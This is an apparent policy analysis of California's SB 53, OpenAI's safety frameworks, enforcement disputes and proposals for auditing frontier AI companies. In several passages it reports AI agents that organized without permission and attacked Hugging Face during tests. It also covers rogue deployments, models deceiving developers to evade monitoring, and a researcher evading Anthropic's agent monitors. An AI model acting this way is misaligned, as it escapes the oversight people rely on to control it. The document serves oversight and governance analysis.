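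The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, incident response, internal governance and the risks of models used inside the company. The law sets no minimum safety standard for any of them. A company that releases a model without testing it for hacking ability has therefore broken the law if its framework promised to test every new model for this, but probably not if it promised to test "where appropriate".

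The company can also change its promise. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Read literally, the law lets it adopt weaker rules, release a model under them and publish the rules almost a month later. SB 53 clearly punishes only a breach, which is one of the four ways a commitment can fail.

A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its text contains no equivalent defence for a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread it.

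Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

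As far as the public knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost much less than $1 billion, so SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if it was the fourth kind of incident. A lawyer could argue either way, because the test was designed to provoke hacking but not deception of OpenAI. The public would not have seen a report anyway, since the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

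SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

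Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned top executives about poor monitoring of models under test. If they had used such a channel, the company would have had to show their warning to its directors as well, and probably to Zico Kolter, who receives whatever the company regularly sends its board. But a quarterly report could have come too late, because only two months passed between the agents' first message to one another and the attack.

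The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) says the framework requires special safeguards at this level to keep a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

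OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and that Midas had misinterpreted the framework. It called the wording ambiguous and said it read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson added that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests. According to the spokesperson, internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that finding. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

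Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Midas argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new model lacked that ability. Gallagher added in an article for Midas, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that OpenAI announced the "associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but conceded on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

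Better tests could narrow the disagreement about the model's autonomy, but they could not establish whether OpenAI had promised safeguards for every model with high cyber risk or only for those that were also autonomous. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule would suit SB 53, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. However, OpenAI published its interpretation of the framework along with the model, which suggests a genuine disagreement rather than a cover-up.

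Other companies have also interpreted their rules in their own favor. Gallagher recounts that in 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as the one SB 53 requires. It also serves as a public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework.

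| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| A model reaches the top level | OpenAI stops developing it further | OpenAI does not deploy it while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
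| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Responsibility | The Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | A company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with SB 53 |

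The new framework is weaker on most of these points, but it covers more risks, including loss of control.

OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, but SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under that law. The attorney general would therefore probably find it harder to fine OpenAI for breaking the Preparedness Framework now than in February. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if OpenAI falsely told the public it was following the older framework.

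Anthropic also has two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy. Anthropic's general promise to pause was in the policy, so SB 53 did not apply when the company dropped the promise in February. Even if the promise had been in the framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing its reasons.

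Keeping two documents has some merit. A company that can be fined for any sentence in its framework will write fewer ambitious ones, and a voluntary policy gives it a place for goals it may not reach. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. But with two documents, a reader who finds a reassuring promise on a company's website has to check which one it comes from.

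### Astra reaches the top cyber threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI preliminarily found that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

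The framework did not specify which safeguards a critical model needed. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. On 18 August, OpenAI promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and took steps to slow training in the meantime. It then designated Astra as critical without updating the framework, according to Not For Private Gain's September review. The safeguards included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI (2026) published a post on Astra's critical capabilities and safeguards on 1 September and released the model two days later.

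OpenAI's pause is good evidence that it takes the threshold seriously, because the pause delayed work on its most important model. It is weaker evidence about the framework, since OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face and might have paused without any framework. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them, which is a fair criticism even if the safeguards were good. Staff who write the standard after the model is finished know which standard would let it launch, and outsiders have no earlier text to compare it with.

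### The missing risk tiers

Midas made its second set of allegations in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes risk tiers from one to three, but the company had published no risk tier for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September.

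Midas was most concerned about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. In the new framework, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade various detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI had reportedly described Astra as "less monitorable" at its launch, so the public had good reason to want to know its tier.

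OpenAI again said it was "confident" it was complying. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in evaluating emerging risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings in its frameworks and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. It had published Preparedness Framework evaluations for GPT-5.6 and Astra. OpenAI did not explain in these replies why the tiers were missing.

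The text of the framework gives OpenAI a better defence than its spokesperson did. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing a model's tier.

However, OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and documents the results of its risk assessments in a report for each model. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its framework, it should have published a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it has to explain why. It could also argue that its published tests of Astra's ability to do AI research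 are part of that summary under another heading, since the framework counts self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk.

To resolve this, the attorney general's office could ask OpenAI for the loss-of-control assessment and check when OpenAI wrote it, without needing to test Astra.

### What the attorney general has done

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

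Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports that he sued for public nuisance and under California's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. The competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the suit, as reported, concerns agents that escaped during tests rather than either of Midas's complaints.

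Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office to share information and advance industry-wide safety standards.

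To win a penalty under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework, misled people, or failed to publish or report something the law requires. In the nuisance case, he can argue that OpenAI endangered the public, regardless of what it had promised. He is asking for both money and a court order to stop the risky activities, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its framework.

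OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants a stronger law. In August it asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security standards throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs, but might also be necessary. The proposal would at least cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

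### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into the dangers that AI products may pose to consumers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies it is examining. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a post on a consultancy's website, reports that the agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September and told CBS News that it had begun in the summer. The agency also plans to ask METR for information. The FTC has not said whether it is examining the companies' safety statements, so the post's title is a prediction.

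The prediction is plausible because the FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Its policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a developer tells customers that its agents run in "isolated" environments, it should already have evidence that someone checked the isolation. The FTC also does not have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

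A company's promise about its future conduct is harder to substantiate in advance. The FTC could presumably ask whether the company meant to keep the promise and had the staff to do so.

### Whether breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money gains by breaking a rule if

G > pF + C

where G is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and C is every other cost.

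Suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue can release a model a week early by skipping an assessment it promised. One week's revenue is about $9.6 million, while the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000.

This exaggerates the temptation, because customers would keep paying for the old model during the extra week. If the new model raised revenue by 5%, the week would be worth about $480,000. Assuming no other costs, the company would then gain by breaking the rule only if the chance of a maximum fine was below 48%. The fine deters larger companies less. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

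Repeated violations could raise the total, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. If a court counted the missing tiers as one violation for each of the three releases, it could fine OpenAI up to $3 million. If it counted a separate violation for each of the four risk categories in each release, the maximum would be $12 million, more than a week's revenue for the smallest company the penalty covers.

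The other costs may well be larger than the fine. The smaller developer would lose $5 million a year if a proven violation drove away customers worth 1% of its revenue. A violation could also attract lawsuits under other laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety assurances, including advertisements aimed at parents, with what its products did. But federal law can override SB 53, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws. If Congress did so, the chance of a fine under SB 53 could fall to zero.

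This calculation does not explain the missing risk tiers very well. Publishing a tier takes one line and delays nothing, so OpenAI had little to gain by leaving it out unless the tier would have alarmed people. OpenAI may not have assigned anyone to do it. A possible fine of $1 million is a reasonable incentive to assign someone such a small task.

SB 53's fine gives a company little incentive to keep a promise that would delay a major release. The company may also be able to avoid breaking the promise by rewriting its framework first and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The fine therefore falls mostly on companies that break their promises through haste or neglect.

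## Proposals for auditing AI companies as organizations

A state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework only if someone finds out. Most of the evidence is inside the company, in release records, alert logs and what employees remember. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims and practices by someone with access to this kind of unpublished information.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Several of them work for organizations that would probably do some of the auditing, including METR and AIUC, so they have a stake in the idea. Two narrower proposals are compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks only whether a company follows its own framework, and internal audit teams that report to the board.

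### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the wrong model. Companies have research models, customized versions and internal tools besides their main product. Someone who audited only OpenAI's released models in June 2026 would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
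- The company changes the system after the audit. It can keep the same model but add a tool or loosen a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when other software hands it one step at a time.
- The company guards its product well and its own network badly. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

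Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company handles incidents and whether staff cut corners. Examining it also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a test report deserves less weight if its author's manager announced the launch date before the report was written.

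### Four levels of assurance

Some auditors check nearly everything themselves, while others take the company's word for most of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers what sort of audit a company has passed.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor has to assume | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside; an organization chart; written statements; key staff | The company's statements are true | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
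| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the models' internals; test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | The company's own tests give the same results when rerun, and it followed its release procedure this time |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size |
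| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to evade them |

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost such a company at most about 0.2% of its revenue.

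In January, AAL-1 was feasible and some evaluators had tried it. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment starting soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

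AAL-1 is weak on organizational claims even when everyone is honest. If an auditor working at this level had asked Anthropic in the spring of 2026 whether its hacking tests were cut off from the internet, the staff would have said yes and believed it.

At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and can catch a company that publishes only its favorable test results or ignores its own procedures. But the auditor still works from samples, and would have found the open connection at Irregular only if it had chosen to examine a contractor's machines.

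An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, because the company cannot declare anything off limits. But Brundage and colleagues would not expect a very suspicious government to rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

### What it would take to rule out deception

One proposal is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company has used its chips. Training a large model takes so much computing that it is hard to hide from an auditor who knows how many chips the company has.

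Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do about 10²⁶ operations a month, which is roughly the amount of training compute at which a model falls under SB 53. If the records account for 97% of the company's computing, training a model of that size on the remaining 3% would take more than two and a half years. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the company hasn't secretly trained one this year.

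Smaller jobs are much easier to hide. If removing the safeguards from an existing model took 10²² operations, the company could do it in under two and a half hours with the missing 3%. An AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even this.

A company could also falsify its records or hide some of its chips. At AAL-4, the chips would therefore produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run, and inspectors would take some of them apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams would work independently, arrive without warning and attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. Employees could earn a reward for reporting computing that the company had not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues borrow much of this from arms control, and think it might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

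Technical evidence could then establish that a company has no secret models. Other conduct would leave no record on any chip, such as a chief executive talking the head of safety out of an objection.

### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

A compliance review is a smaller undertaking because the company has already written the standard. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper on GovAI's website, poses six questions for a company that wants one:

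1. Who could conduct the review?
2. What information could the reviewer use?
3. How could the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What could the company or reviewer disclose to outsiders?
5. How could the findings affect development and deployment?
6. When could the reviews take place?

For each question, the paper suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach. In an invented example, a minimalist company might hire a law firm once, choose which documents the firm reads, ask it to look for obvious breaches and announce only that the review took place. A bad result would have no consequences. A more ambitious company might hire AI specialists every year, let them interview staff, publish a summary and promise to respond to each finding. In a comprehensive review, the reviewers might choose their own evidence, test whether the procedures work and report before each major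 release. The release could not go ahead until the company had fixed any serious breach.

Such reviews could make companies more careful and reassure their boards and the public. The paper also lists drawbacks, including the expense, the risk of leaks and the damage to a company's reputation if the reviewer finds a breach. Anthropic already arranges a check about once a year of whether it has followed the procedures in its policy.

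A company can pass a compliance review by promising less. In March 2026, a reviewer could not have faulted Anthropic for abandoning its general commitment to pause, because the policy no longer included it. A reviewer also has to interpret the text. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the result would have depended on whether the reviewer accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework. Even so, a reviewer examining the framework before the release would have raised that question while OpenAI could still clarify the wording or add the safeguards.

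### An internal audit team

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends that developers have a permanent team that evaluates how well the company manages its risks. Banks and most listed companies already have such a team. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

Schuett explains where the team fits using the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists, for example in security or compliance, who help and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

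At an AI company, the team that trains a model might test it for dangerous abilities, and a safety team might question the results. The internal auditors would check whether the safety team had enough time to read the results and whether its objections changed anything, without repeating the tests themselves.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because well-run companies may also be more likely to pay for good auditors.

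A team like this could help OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff of its own. An internal auditor following up alerts in June 2026 might have learned of the agents' message board before the incident response leaders did, and told the committee. But the team would have to report directly to the committee, because most of the company's directors are less involved in these questions and closer to the business.

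Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. A chief executive who sets the head auditor's salary can influence the audit without giving any improper orders. The board can reduce this risk by controlling the audit team's budget and by hiring and dismissing its head.

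### Three ways to check a veto

The claim "unsafe releases are escalated and can be vetoed" is true only if warnings reach someone who has the authority to stop a release and is able to use that authority. The three designs would check this differently.

| Design | Records | Interviews | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the whole company at AAL-2 | Release checklists, escalation logs, records of decisions, past incidents | Staff in safety, security, policy and product | Releases and severe alerts, including those involving internal models |
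| Compliance review | The safety framework and whatever approvals it requires | People to whom the framework gives a duty | Releases that the framework covers, checked against each required step |
| Internal audit | Anything the board allows the team to see, including drafts and messages | Any employee, more than once if necessary | A few cases every month, with return visits to earlier problems |

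An auditor at AAL-1 would mainly read the organization chart and ask key staff who reports to whom. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow major release decisions as the company made them.

Auditors need to draw their sample from a full list of releases and alerts and follow each case forward. If they pick cases from the escalation log, they will find only warnings that somebody escalated. The 27 June advice to let OpenAI's run continue, for example, may never have appeared in such a log.

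Suppose a company made 60 release decisions last year and failed to escalate six that it should have. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 32% chance of missing all six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor has to examine 23. With so few decisions, reading all 60 would be better.

The power to veto is harder to check because it may never have been used. An auditor could separately ask the head of safety and the head of product about the last release that anyone tried to stop, then compare their accounts with messages from that week. If both remember an argument and the launch date moved, the veto probably has some force. If neither can think of a case, the auditor should report that the veto has not been tested.

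The designs could also lead to different conclusions from the same facts. If a framework requires escalation only "where appropriate", a compliance reviewer might find no breach in any of the six cases, while an internal auditor could tell the board that the rule itself is too loose.

### What METR has seen so far

The broadest outside assessment to date is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents internally, how they had designed their models and what had gone wrong. Some companies privately reported incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

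METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

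The events at OpenAI that summer fit these conclusions fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so this wasn't a rogue deployment in the full sense. But the agents organized themselves without permission for weeks, and OpenAI traced and stopped them once it investigated properly.

The report goes beyond AAL-1 in important ways, since METR studied several companies at once and examined unreleased models. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring agents, and got past the monitors with modest effort. The researcher thought the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Still, METR depended on the companies for much of its information, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look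 readable. It also mostly studied the agents and the monitoring, not who could stop a release.

METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at launch. It has continued this approach with Anthropic, publishing reviews of two sections of the company's August Risk Report and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research in October. A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, dated 22 October in METR's *Updates*, found gaps that outsiders could not have seen. Nobody outside OpenAI is publicly known to have checked the fixes it has reported.

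Outside evaluators' access to AI developers remains uneven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of individual models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic each time. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR did them without the developers' involvement.

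### Objections to audits

Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit pays them and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. The proposal also calls for standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for easy terms. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor.

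METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations and refusing payment for its assessments. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year per company, that would fund audits of five companies for just under three years, assuming METR did nothing else. But METR still depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next. Only a legal duty to admit auditors would remove the pressure on METR to please them.

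Expertise for auditing a whole AI company is scarcer than money. An auditor needs to understand machine learning, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and AI companies want to hire the people who do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor subcontract the specialized parts, and that the field set up a program to accredit auditors. They also hope to automate routine checks. These measures would take years to put in place, and a law that required audits before then might produce a lot of bad ones.

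Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues add that some auditors could read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises, and that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share. The worry is reasonable, since a breach at an auditor that works with every leading developer could be worse than a breach at any one of them. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

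An audit can also turn into box-ticking, as the Nimrod safety case did. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and widen the audit when something looks wrong. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. The new body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. It might also repeat a few audits from scratch each year, which would reveal more than reading the auditors' paperwork.

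Finally, audit findings go out of date. METR collected the evidence for its May report in February and March, and the first OpenAI agent left a message for the others a week before the report came out. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically check things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

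More frequent audits detect a change sooner but do not prevent it. If a company quietly stops following a rule on a random day, a yearly audit detects this after six months on average, and a quarterly audit after about six weeks.

Even a perfect auditor could establish only what a company has done and is doing now, because its executives have not yet made next year's decisions. On 23 February 2026, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic's policy still contained its commitment to pause, but the company replaced the policy the next day.

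### Employees as a check on what auditors see

Employees may know about documents that an auditor doesn't know to ask for. Suppose 20 people at a company of 5,000 know about a serious problem that is missing from the files. If the auditor interviews 50 employees at random, there is about an 18% chance of reaching at least one of the 20. If each of the 20 independently has a 10% chance of coming forward, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will.

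That figure depends heavily on whether people feel safe coming forward. If fear reduces each person's chance of doing so from 10% to 2%, the auditor's chance of hearing from anyone drops to 33%.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026, two days after signing the White House accord on independent audits. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other critics of self-regulation, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and later repeated the accusation without giving further evidence.

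The researchers deny it and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for one of the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. One of the three said, either publicly or to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that they believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

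Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit, and a company that could never dismiss anyone for leaking would be unwilling to let auditors in. Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who is about to meet an outside investigator now knows that a colleague with a similar role lost his job, and may decide to say less.

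The law gives such an employee limited help because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to a private group like METR. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided the auditors follow good practice. An audit contract could also specify what employees may discuss, let the auditor interview them without a manager present, and require the company to tell the auditor if it dismisses someone who took part. OpenAI's board could have an independent lawyer examine the three dismissals and publish the conclusion.

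Schuett wants internal audit to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee could then report a problem without taking confidential information outside the company. This would work only if employees believed that the auditors answered to the board.

### The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813

Congress has two versions of the FRONTIER Act, and neither was law as of early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties varying by developer size. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of differing state ones.

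Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the original, has since proposed a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the new bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

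The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing works only with meaningful standards to audit against, so verifiers might check companies mostly against rules the companies wrote. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards.

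In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the original FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. For instance, an auditor asking months later about the advice of 27 June would have to rely on people's memories unless somebody had written down the reasons that day.

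California has gone further than Congress. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as part of a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems. The law sets the criteria for designating these organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from certain audits after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

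The laws apply to assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include checking who can stop a release, because SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover internal governance. But as Xinhua describes them, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

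Companies will have to choose auditors long before California's register exists, because the White House's deadline for hiring them is 31 December 2026. Koch reports that the accord calls for an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company could apparently comply by hiring a firm that only tests its models. Outsiders will learn more from the contract than from the firm's name, since the contract determines whether the auditor can choose its own samples and publish its findings.
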